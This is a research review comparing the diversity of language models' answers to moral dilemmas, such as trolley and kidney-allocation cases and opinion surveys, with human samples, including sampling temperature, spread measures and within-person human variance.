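# Reduced diversity of moral responses from language models compared with human samples

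## Language models, moral questions and human samples

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, and assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Many people ask these assistants about right and wrong, and researchers ask them moral questions in bulk. When researchers ask one model the same contested question many times, or ask many models once each, the answers usually vary much less than those from a group of people.

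In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander on a footbridge can stop it only by pushing a large man into its path, which kills him. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a farming population in Nicaragua, cites earlier research in which about half of participants call pushing the right thing to do. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* cites research in which only a minority would push. By either estimate, a hundred people would give a mix of answers.

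Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, put the dilemma to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 100 times in each of four wordings. One wording named the dilemma and asked for "Yes or No", another swapped the order to "No or Yes", a third described the scene in full, and the last asked whether pushing is morally permissible. GPT-4o answered No in 97% to 100% of runs on every wording. At the same settings, it gave a mixture of Yes, No and refusals on one version of another trolley question, so the settings did not force the uniform answers. By contrast, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that works through a problem in text before it answers, chose Yes in 43% of runs on the full description and refused in 30%.

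How much less diverse are models' moral responses than people's, across different dilemmas and models? What causes the gap, and how much of it comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant? What does the gap mean for anyone who wants to use models in place of human raters, who are paid to answer surveys, judge texts or label data?

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At every step the model takes in the text so far, meaning the question plus whatever it has already written, and computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

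$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $K$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $p_i$ is the probability that token $i$ comes next. The user or the company running the model chooses the temperature $T$, a positive number. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. The program then samples a token (draws one at random according to these probabilities), adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

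A low temperature stretches the differences between scores and a high one shrinks them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Score of the token | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
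| 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Changing the temperature $T$ doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and as $T$ grows without limit, the tokens approach equal probability. Setting $T$ to zero would mean dividing by zero, so most software always picks the top token in that case.

For a yes-or-no dilemma, only two tokens matter much, so the formula is simpler. If No scores $d$ points above Yes, the probability of No is $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$. With a lead of 4 points, No has a probability of 98.2% at temperature 1, so about two in a hundred runs would produce a Yes. At temperature 2, the probability of No is still 88.1%. Lowering it to 60% would take a temperature of almost 10, and because the same temperature applies to the whole vocabulary, any answer longer than a word would be gibberish. Raising the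 temperature therefore does little to diversify the answers when one leads by that much.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, sample at temperature 1 because that setting leaves the model's own probabilities unscaled. An experiment at temperature zero would show almost no spread in answers even if the model gave Yes a probability of 49%.

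Researchers estimate a model's response distribution, the share of its answers that falls on each option, either from token probabilities or by counting repeated answers. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) uses both methods. Its dilemmas call for an answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and for seven of its eight models the experimenters recorded the probability of each digit as the first token. Token probabilities are not available for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they sampled 20 separate answers at temperature 1 and counted how often each digit appeared.

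Researchers can read a verdict's probability directly from the model only if the verdict is the first token. When a model writes a paragraph before giving its verdict, too many different texts lead to the same verdict for anyone to add up their probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different texts of twenty tokens. Researchers therefore have to sample repeatedly, asking the same question many times, each time in a new conversation, and counting the answers. In a single conversation, earlier answers would become part of the text that the model continues.

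### Why identical prompts can give different answers

Most of the variation between runs comes from the random draw of tokens. Each token depends on the ones before it, so two runs that first differ at a single word can end in opposite verdicts.

A model's answers to the same prompt can differ even at temperature zero. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round during these additions, a different order can slightly shift the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. If two tokens are nearly tied, that shift can change which one the model picks. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which attributes the inconsistent output of almost all commercial model services mainly to changes in load, and therefore in batch size.

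Companies may also change the software around a model without changing the model's name. Himmelreich asked GPT-4o the same question, about pulling a lever to divert the trolley, on 5 March and 14 March 2026. With the same model version and settings, the share of Yes answers fell from 30% to 14%. He suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or other software between the model and the user, but he could not confirm this. A 16-point shift is large compared with many of the differences researchers want to measure, so a model's response distribution needs a date as well as a version number.

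### The two stages of training

Developers shape these probabilities in two stages. The first stage produces a base model by training on an enormous quantity of text from the web and books, adjusting the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. If the texts that discuss a question divide evenly between two answers, the best prediction puts about half the probability on each, so this kind of training favors a spread. But the spread reflects what people have written, so unlike in an opinion poll, someone who posts about a subject every day counts for far more than someone who never does.

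A base model makes a poor assistant because it may continue a question with more questions, as in an exam paper, instead of an answer. The second stage of training, post-training, addresses this, usually through some combination of the following methods.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers written by people or other models, and train the model to predict those answers. The training is still next-token prediction, but on a much smaller and more selective set of texts. If the example answers all treat a moral question the same way, the model learns to treat it that way too.

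In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model so that its answers receive a higher predicted reward, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the model they started with.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but no reward model. It trains the language model directly to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, using a copy of the starting model as the reference point.

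In their usual form, none of these methods trains the model to match the share of people who hold each view. Both mathematical analysis and experiments can help show whether the methods make minority answers disappear. The experiments are possible because some developers release the base model alongside the assistant. In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) test both versions of several model families, including Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2. Outsiders can use only the finished assistant for GPT-4o and Claude, and they cannot tell from its answers alone which stage of training produced a given tendency.

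### The questions researchers ask

Trolley cases have the longest history. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the problem in 1967, and Judith Thomson later added variants (*Early ethics*). In the basic case, pulling a lever sends the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that about four-fifths of participants approve of pulling the lever. Every variant keeps the choice between five deaths and one, so any change in people's answers has to come from other details, such as whether the bystander uses a lever or his hands.

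*Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents' Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* uses the usual coding. Participants say whether the act is morally acceptable. A Yes counts as a utilitarian judgment, which is based on the best outcome, and a No counts as a deontological one, which treats some acts as wrong even if they save more lives. Himmelreich has doubts about the utilitarian label because a Yes in human participants is sometimes associated with self-centered or antisocial attitudes, which have little to do with impartial concern for everyone's good.

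Moral-foundations questionnaires are based on a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. In one format, people rate how much such concerns matter to their moral judgments. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, use a version in which respondents first place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. In another format, respondents read short scenes in which somebody violates a single principle. Examples in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) include a professor who gives a student a bad grade out of dislike (fairness) and an American ambassador who jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty).

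Everyday dilemmas are closer to what users bring to a chat assistant. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly, for instance by refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school. Taubenfeld and colleagues had a language model write scenarios from items in psychological questionnaires, and kept the 2,262 that human checkers approved unanimously. In one, a manager who fears layoffs as much as the rest of the team asks whether to admit the fear or hide it. The model under test replies in free text, and a second model identifies which of two courses of action the reply favors.

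Allocation choices are about who should receive something scarce, such as the only available donor organ, or who should bear an unavoidable harm. *Beyond Sycophancy* includes such choices among its 78 dilemmas, along with questions about how severe a punishment should be and how to weigh privacy against security. The best-known source of human answers about distributing harm is the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot spare everyone.

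Opinion surveys are the broadest category. Hu and colleagues combine 20 datasets, including large multi-country surveys such as Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and the European Social Survey. Many survey items are not strictly moral questions, but they tend to come with the most carefully drawn human samples, which matter a good deal when comparing the spread of responses.

### What a human sample can represent

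A human sample is the group of people whose answers a study collects, normally one answer per person and question. Its response distribution describes those people. Whether it also describes a country, or humanity, depends on how they came to be in the study. Survey organizations try to recruit people in proportions that match the population, or reweight the answers afterwards. Of the 20 datasets in *SIMBENCH*, 8 use representative sampling. Other studies take whoever is at hand:

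- Russo and colleagues use the verdicts of Reddit commenters, who chose both the forum and the posts they replied to.
- *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) draws on 2,159 adults, all fluent in English, whom the researchers paid through the recruitment platform Prolific.
- *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) has 132 participants, 94 of them under 35 and 114 of them European, and cautions against carrying its findings over to other cultures.

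Moral answers vary by country. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports 70,000 responses to three sacrificial dilemmas. The qualitative pattern was the same in every country, but the strength of the preferences differed substantially. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists country scores from the Moral Machine data, on a scale from 0 for the weakest preference among 117 countries to 1 for the strongest. For sparing the larger group, the United States scores 0.68, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. These scores are relative, so Japan's zero does not mean that Japanese respondents ignored the number of lives at stake. A model that fails to match an American sample might in principle be close to a Japanese one.

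The number of answers per question also matters, and it is often much smaller than a study's total number of participants. The 2,159 Prolific participants each judged two of 135 dilemmas under one of four conditions, or about eight judgments per dilemma and condition. Taubenfeld and colleagues used ten annotators per scenario. If a population is evenly split on a dilemma, at least eight of ten people drawn at random from it will still take the same side about 11% of the time. Agreement among ten people on a single scenario is therefore weak evidence about everyone else, and a study of this design has to rely on averages over many scenarios.

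Model runs are cheap, so researchers can collect many of them. Park and colleagues collected about 1,000 per study and treated each one as a participant. But the runs all come from the same probabilities, while human participants have different upbringings. In that respect, the runs are at least as much like one person answering a thousand times, and that person would probably repeat answers too.

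## How spread is measured and which spread is compared

Researchers need a measure of how spread out each set of answers is to compare a thousand runs of one model with a thousand people. Several measures are in use, and the choice of measure can change which set counts as more spread out. Researchers also have to choose which variation to count, because answers can differ between repeats, people, wordings and questions.

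### Measures for a single question

Suppose that people split 60/40 on a yes-or-no dilemma, with Yes ahead, and that a model answers Yes in 98% of its runs.

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of answers that match the most common one. If $p$ is the share of Yes answers, agreement is $\max(p, 1-p)$, which ranges from 0.5 for an even split to 1 when every answer is the same. Taubenfeld and colleagues use this measure for both annotators and models.

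Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. With Yes coded as 1 and No as 0, it equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of Yes answers. Doubling it gives the probability that two randomly drawn answers differ, which is 48% for the people in the example and 4% for the model.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next answer is, in bits:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answers choosing option $i$. Entropy is 0 when all answers are the same and 1 bit for an even split between two options.

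| Measure | People (60/40) | Model (98/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Variance | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Entropy | 0.97 bits | 0.14 bits |

None of these measures takes account of which option is ahead. A model that answered No 60% of the time would score exactly the same as the people on all three. To catch that difference, researchers use a distance between the two response distributions. The total variation distance between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

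$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$$

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, 38 of every 100 answers would have to move, so the distance is 0.38. For the model that favors No 60/40, it is 0.20, even though that model's spread matches the human spread. When there are two options, total variation distance is the difference between the two Yes shares, which Taubenfeld and colleagues call the distributional gap.

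Earth mover's distance also counts how far the answers have to move, which matters on rating scales. If $F_P(k)$ is the share of answers at or below point $k$ on the scale, the distance is

$$EMD(P,Q) = \sum_k |F_P(k) - F_Q(k)|$$

Suppose everyone in a human sample chooses 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. A model that always chooses 5 and a model that always chooses 7 both have a total variation distance of 1 from the sample, the maximum, but their earth mover's distances are 1 and 3. In the yes-or-no example, the two answers are one step apart, so the earth mover's distance is also 0.38.

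*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both distances and the Jensen–Shannon distance. To compute the latter, one averages the two distributions, takes the entropy of the result, subtracts the average of the two original entropies, and takes the square root. In the example, this distance is 0.43.

On a rating scale, the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about which sample is more diverse. If half of a sample answers 1 and half answers 7, the variance is 9 and the entropy is 1 bit. If the sample spreads evenly over all seven points, the variance drops to 4 but the entropy rises to 2.8 bits. Variance is therefore better for detecting polarization, and entropy for detecting how many different answers a sample contains. A claim that a model is "less diverse" than people on a rating scale needs to include the name of the measure.

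### Matching the averages without the spread

Many studies report how well a model's ratings correlate with average human ratings across a set of questions. This correlation can be high even when the model's ratings of each question don't vary at all, as in these made-up ratings on a scale from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral).

| Act | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Model's rating in every run |
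|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing from a charity | −3.0 | 1.2 | −3 |
| Reading a partner's messages | −1.2 | 2.1 | −1 |
| Eating meat | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Reporting a colleague's small theft | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Giving a kidney to a stranger | 3.1 | 1.1 | 3 |

The model's ratings correlate with the human means at 0.996. But people disagree a good deal about eating meat, while the model rates it the same every time.

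*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a paper about the reliability of test scores, divides the total variance of a model's scores into the variance of the average score from question to question and the average variance among repeated answers to one question. The same division works for people. In the table above, the human ratings have a variance of about 4.6 between questions and 3.3 within them, while the model's ratings have 4.6 between questions and zero within. Correlation with human means uses only the variance between questions, so it doesn't measure moral disagreement, which is entirely within questions.

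Real models come fairly close to this pattern. Dillion and colleagues had 727 Americans rate 144 moral scenarios on the same scale and compared the averages with ratings from four models. The correlations ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, to 0.97 for GPT-5, from 2025. They then asked each model to rate every scenario 500 times and treated the results as a predicted human distribution. This was consistently among the weakest of the five methods they tried for predicting the human spread.

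### Five kinds of variation

Repeated sampling holds the model and prompt fixed, but studies differ in what they repeat. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, ran each model 60 times through a series of 14 choices between two patients. They kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation because human participants also remember their earlier answers. Each run starts afresh, but the answers within a run can influence one another.

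When many models are asked once each, the spread in their answers includes differences between companies, training data and training methods, so it depends on which models are in the pool. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one model from each of ten series, because models in the same series may share training data, which would make agreement look higher than it is. As a check, they also compared one model from each of eight developers with eight annotators and got similar results.

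Rewording or reordering a question can produce variation that looks like moral disagreement. If a model always gave a kidney to whichever patient the prompt described first, its pooled answers to both orders would split 50/50, even though it gave the same answer every time to each prompt. Some models do respond to order. When Dickerson and colleagues described Patient B before Patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, changed its preferred patient in 5 of the 14 cases, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, changed its preferred patient in none.

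*Brittlebench* (2026), which studies whether models answer test questions correctly, derives a formula that splits variance into parts due to the questions, alterations to the prompt and repeated runs, although its main analysis uses only the first two parts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that alternative wordings have to keep the task and the answer format the same, which matters for moral questions. If one wording asks whether pushing is permissible and another asks whether the model would push, different answers may both be sincere because the questions are different.

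In persona prompting, a researcher deliberately adds variation by telling the model to answer as a retired Polish teacher, then as a young Brazilian engineer, and so on, then pools the answers. Much of the resulting spread comes from the researcher's choice of personas. To address this, *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compared the variability within each simulated individual with the variability across the simulated population. None of the models tested, which are now old, reached human-like diversity.

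When researchers pool answers from different questions before measuring the spread, differences between questions can be mistaken for variation within each question. A model that answers Yes in every run of ten dilemmas and No in every run of ten others has a pooled split of 50/50, even though its answer to each dilemma never varies. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the spread for each question separately and then averaging.

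### Variation between people and within one person

People vary for two reasons. They differ from one another, and the same person may answer differently on another day. The law of total variance separates the two exactly. If $X$ is an answer and $i$ is the person giving it, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathrm{Var}_i\big(E[X \mid i]\big) + E_i\big[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid i)\big]$$

The first term, the variance between persons, measures how much people's long-run averages differ. The second, the average variance within a person, measures how much each person's answers vary around their own average.

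Two different populations can both produce a 60/40 split. In one, 60% of people always say Yes and 40% always say No, so all of the variance of 0.24 is between persons. In the other, each person says Yes with a probability of 60%, so all of the variance is within persons. An ordinary survey asks each person only once, so researchers can't distinguish the two populations from its results.

Separating them requires asking the same questions repeatedly, which a few researchers have done. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and obesity. In the larger of two studies, participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session included the same six pairs twice, mixed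 in with dozens of other pairs, and the order of the patients and their features was shuffled. The analysis covers 52 participants.

For three of the six pairs, the group was divided. On the first of these, participants chose their own usual patient 85.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14.1 percentage points across participants. Someone who makes their usual choice a share $s$ of the time has a variance of $s(1-s)$. Averaged over a group with mean $m$ and standard deviation $d$, that comes to $m(1-m) - d^2$, or about 0.102 for this pair. The total variance follows from the overall split, and subtraction gives the part between persons:

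| Contested pair | Overall split | Total variance | Between persons | Within a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63.2 / 36.8 | 0.233 | 0.131 | 0.102 |
| Second | 52.9 / 47.1 | 0.249 | 0.152 | 0.097 |
| Third | 71.9 / 28.1 | 0.202 | 0.117 | 0.085 |

These figures are rough, and they slightly understate the share of variance within a person because each person gave at most 20 answers to a pair. Even so, around two-fifths of the variance on contested pairs comes from people departing from their own usual answer. On the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, participants repeated their own answers at least 99% of the time.

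Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. On all three contested pairs, participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on the second pair, for example). *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. These participants changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often on harder pairs. Participants who weighed more features of the patients also gave less stable answers.

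When a researcher asks a model for its own view many times, the variance in its answers is most naturally compared with the variance within one person, because every run uses the same training and prompt. Variance across different models, or across personas given to one model, is better compared with the variance between people.

The prompt can change this. In a second experiment, on family values in 32 countries, Dillion and colleagues told models to answer as one randomly selected participant, and repeated this 500 times per question. A model that followed this instruction correctly would answer as a newly selected person each time, so its answers should show the total variance. A base model might do something similar without the instruction, because it learned to continue texts by many different writers.

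### Comparing one model with a crowd

An obvious objection to most comparisons between models and human samples is that repeated runs of one model resemble one person answering repeatedly. We would expect a hundred answers from one person to vary less than the answers of a hundred people.

Dickerson and colleagues reply that they are testing whether a deployed system's answers match the aggregate of human judgments, not treating the model as a population. They make this comparison because in practice people query a single system over and over. Suppose a thousand hospitals each face the 60/40 dilemma. About 400 will hear the minority answer if each asks a different person, but only about 20 will if they all ask the model that splits 98/2. That difference affects patients regardless of whether the model is more like a person or a crowd.

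They also point out that models failed to reproduce individual participants' choices after seeing examples of those participants' earlier decisions, and they take this as a sign that the mismatch isn't an artifact of sampling. This is weaker support because it concerns steerability, meaning how well a model can imitate particular people, and doesn't establish how much a model's default answer ought to vary.

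I would side with the reply whenever the subject is the effect of a model on many users or many decisions. The same goes for a study that uses model runs in place of survey respondents, since whoever does that has already chosen to treat the model as a population. (Counting a thousand runs as a thousand independent participants causes a further problem, with standard errors.)

The objection is right when someone draws conclusions about the model itself, for example that it is more rigid or less troubled by hard cases than a person. The fair comparison is then with one person's repeated answers. Someone with a settled view on the footbridge dilemma would give the same answer a hundred times, and few people would consider that a defect.

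The kidney data allow this stricter comparison. The 98/2 model in the worked example has a variance of 0.02, about a fifth of the average within-person variance on the contested pairs. So on questions that people find difficult, the model varies less than even a typical individual. On easy questions, where people give the same answer at least 99% of the time, it would vary slightly more than a person. The human figures also include the effects of shuffled order and any changes in people's lives over two weeks, so a careful test would shuffle the order for the model too.

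The objection is much weaker against comparisons between models. Ten models from different companies are at least separate systems, and the fact that each is a single system doesn't require it to agree with the others.

### What ten annotators can show

Estimates of human disagreement often rest on about ten answers per question, so chance can reverse the majority. If 60% of a population would answer Yes and 40% No, 17% of random groups of ten will have a No majority and another 20% will tie.

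Averaging over many questions removes much of this random error, but not the bias in measuring agreement in small groups. Any chance imbalance raises $\max(p, 1-p)$, in either direction. For a population that is exactly evenly split, the average agreement is 62% among ten annotators, 59% among twenty answers, and 54% among a hundred. Taubenfeld and colleagues compare ten annotators with twenty samples per model, so the bias is a little larger for the people, which makes the difference between people and models look smaller than it is. For the comparison across models, they used ten models to match the ten annotators, which avoids this mismatch.

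A second bias works in the opposite direction. Researchers often sort questions by how divided the annotators were and look at the models' answers to the most divisive ones. But a population split 70/30 produces a 5–5 tie among ten annotators about 10% of the time, compared with 25% for an evenly split population. The questions that look most divisive therefore include some on which people have a clear majority view, and the gap between people and models looks larger than it is on those questions. One remedy is to use one group of annotators to sort the questions and another to measure human agreement.

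Distances have a similar problem. Even a model whose probabilities matched a 60/40 population perfectly would show an average total variation distance of 0.12 from groups of ten annotators. That is well below the 0.38 in the worked example but large enough to matter when two models differ by a few points. A useful baseline is the distance between two halves of the same human sample. Dillion and colleagues compared the average ratings of two such halves and found a difference of 0.23 points on the scale from −4 to 4, so a model within 0.23 points of the human average is about as close as another group of people would be.

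How researchers count undecided annotators can also affect the comparison. Taubenfeld and colleagues let annotators say the two actions were about equally good and counted each such answer as half a vote for either side, but told the models to commit to one action. Half-votes pull the human split toward 50/50, so this could exaggerate the difference between humans and models. But only 7% of the annotations were neutral, and dropping them left the main conclusions unchanged. They treated people as broadly agreeing on a question only if agreement reached 80%, partly to make it less likely that noise from a small pool of annotators would hide or reverse the majority view.

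## One model asked the same moral question many times

Park and colleagues came across the lack of variation by accident. They were testing whether a language model could replace the participants in psychology experiments, and took their experiments from Many Labs 2, in which psychologists repeated 28 published studies with thousands of new participants. Half of the studies didn't suit a text-only model, for instance because they used pictures or handwriting. The researchers ran each of the other 14 about 1,000 times on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in late 2022, at temperature 1.

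Park and colleagues had fixed their statistical analysis in advance, but they could not carry it out for six of the 14 studies. In each, at least 99% of runs gave the same answer to a question that the analysis depended on. For example, comparing liberals with conservatives requires some of each. They called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered contested questions about as uniformly as people would answer a simple arithmetic problem. In one of the other studies, a milder form of this uniformity greatly inflated the measured effect.

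### Three moral studies with almost no variation

The trolley study includes both the lever and the footbridge dilemmas. The model answered that pushing the man was impermissible in all 1,030 runs, whereas 17% of the 6,842 people in Many Labs 2 called it permissible. The model's answers about the lever varied, with 36% of runs answering "permissible", so neither the temperature nor the answer format forced the uniform answers about the footbridge.

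The model answered "permissible" zero times out of 1,030, so its probability of giving that answer is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. By the softmax formula, the score for "impermissible" must then be at least 5.8 points higher than the score for "permissible". A lead of 1.6 points would reproduce the human split of 83/17.

In the side-effect study, the chairman of a company makes a decision with a side effect that is harmful in one version and helpful in another. Participants rate on a seven-point scale how much blame or praise he deserves. The model gave him the most blame possible in all 520 runs of the harmful version, and 49% of people did the same. It gave him the most praise possible in 516 of 520 runs of the helpful version, but hardly any people did.

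In the moral-foundations study, the model's answer on the political scale was "strongly conservative" in 1,026 of 1,030 runs and the middle option in the other four. The human sample was 38% liberal, 39% moderate and 23% conservative.

### Answers that depend on the order of the options

Park and colleagues then reversed the order of the answer options, putting "strongly liberal" last instead of "strongly conservative". The model chose "strongly liberal" in 99.3% of runs, so in both versions it almost always picked the last option.

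The praise ratings flipped as well. After the reversal, 501 of 520 runs gave the chairman no praise at all and only 18 gave him the most possible. These counts allow a rough estimate of how much the content of the options mattered. Suppose the log-odds of the highest praise over none depend on a preference for that answer, $a$, and a preference for the last option on the list, $b$. Then the two orders give

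$$a + b = \ln\frac{516}{3} \approx 5.1 \qquad a - b = \ln\frac{18}{501} \approx -3.3$$

and therefore $a \approx 0.9$ and $b \approx 4.2$. Position counted for more than four times as much as content. With no effect of position, the model would have chosen the highest praise over none about 71% of the time, which is a long way from a "correct answer".

So low variance doesn't have to reflect a stable view. It can come from a tendency to pick a particular place on the list, which goes unnoticed as long as the list stays the same. The rest of the moral-foundations questionnaire supports this reading, because the model's moral ratings hardly changed when its political label moved from one end of the scale to the other. Human conservatives rated concerns about purity 1.44 points higher than human liberals did, while the model's "conservative" runs rated them only 0.19 points higher than its "liberal"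 runs.

Other uniform answers were more stable. Park and colleagues tested nine of them and counted an answer as robust if at least 90% of runs still gave it after the reversal. Six met that threshold, including the footbridge verdict, which more than 99% of runs repeated. When the prompt told the model to answer as a person with a random age, race, religion and education, all 982 runs still called pushing impermissible.

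Within a single ordering, the model gives the same answer more than 99% of the time for both the footbridge verdict and the political label, so this measure can't distinguish them. Pooling the two orders wouldn't help, because the model's political labels would then look like those of a polarized electorate, half strongly conservative and half strongly liberal.

### Probabilities on opinion surveys

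Repeated sampling gives only an estimate of how rare minority answers are. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, instead read the probabilities of the answer letters directly. They built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 questions in the Pew Research Center's American surveys and tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For most questions, one of these models, text-davinci-003, gave a single option a probability above 0.99.

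To compare a model with a group of people on a question, Santurkar and colleagues divided the earth mover's distance between the two response distributions by the largest distance possible on that question, then subtracted the result from 1. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical. Averaged over all questions, text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 with liberals, its best match among five ideological groups, and 0.66 with the very conservative. All 60 demographic groups in the surveys were closer to the American public as a whole than any of the models was.

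The researchers also tested whether the model's answers resembled any group's most common answers. They applied the temperature formula to the human data, lowering the temperature until nearly all the weight fell on each group's most popular option. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers converged on these adjusted answers for liberals and moderates. For example, its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%. The model's answers left out Democrats who disagreed with their group's most common view, but a comparison of only the most popular answers would have suggested that it represented Democrats very well.

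Reordering the options did not change the main results, so they are unlikely to come from a tendency to pick options by position, like the one behind the political label. Santurkar and colleagues told the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of each of 22 groups. They tried three ways of describing each group and kept whichever worked best for each question, which favors the models. Even so, most models moved only modestly closer to the groups, and they still matched some groups much better than others.

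### Sixty runs of the kidney questions

Studies from 2026 find the same pattern in models from 2024 and 2025. In the main experiment by Dickerson and colleagues, each patient has an age, a number of alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis, and a number of dependents. Nine of the 14 pairs differ in only one of these, and five involve a trade-off, such as a younger patient who drinks more. The researchers measured determinism by the share of answers that went to the less popular patient:

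| Respondents | Share of answers for the less popular patient |
|---|---|
| People | 17.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2% |

Each model answered 14 questions 60 times, giving 840 answers. Llama 3.3 70B departed from its usual choice in two of them and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 52, or about 6.2%. "Less popular" here must mean less popular with the model itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favor patients with fewer dependents, contrary to most people, and if the comparison were with people's choices, always disagreeing on even one of the 14 pairs would have put its rate above 7%.

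A second experiment suggests one reason for the uniformity. Dickerson and colleagues made eight patient profiles by combining young or old, rare or frequent drinker, and healthy or with skin cancer in remission. They compared the choices of 289 people on all 28 possible pairs with 30 runs of each model. People generally put age before drinking, but some would choose an older patient over a young one who drank often and had had cancer. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. Such a rule settles every pair that differs on the attribute it puts first, so few pairs are hard to decide, whereas weighing the attributes against one another leaves some of the same pairs nearly balanced.

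The rules were less stable than they appeared from the answers. When the researchers removed earlier answers from the conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. In the 14-pair experiment, the same change altered the preferred patient in 36% of pairs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 29% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and none for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Preferences changed only in pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependents. As with the political label of text-davinci-003, rearranging the questions could turn a model's almost uniform answers into almost uniform opposite answers.

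Dickerson and colleagues also used the easy and contested pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' study of moral stability. On the easy pairs, where one patient was better in every respect, over 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. On the contested pairs, most models often favored the patient whom most people rejected, so a model's uniform answer is not always the majority's. The models gave more weight to the years of life gained and to working hours after the transplant, while people cared more about waiting time and obesity.

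### Coin flips and other ways of not choosing

A single respondent can show that a choice is close by declining to choose, without changing the answer between runs. Individual people can also be undecided, so indecision is a fairer test than variation between runs. Dickerson and colleagues repeated the 14 questions with a third option, flipping a coin. People used it across most of the scenarios, but the models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though still much less than people.

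Models might avoid "flip a coin" because it sounds too casual for a decision about a transplant, so the researchers tried other ways to express indecision: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or more information is needed. The wording affected the responses of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare with every wording.

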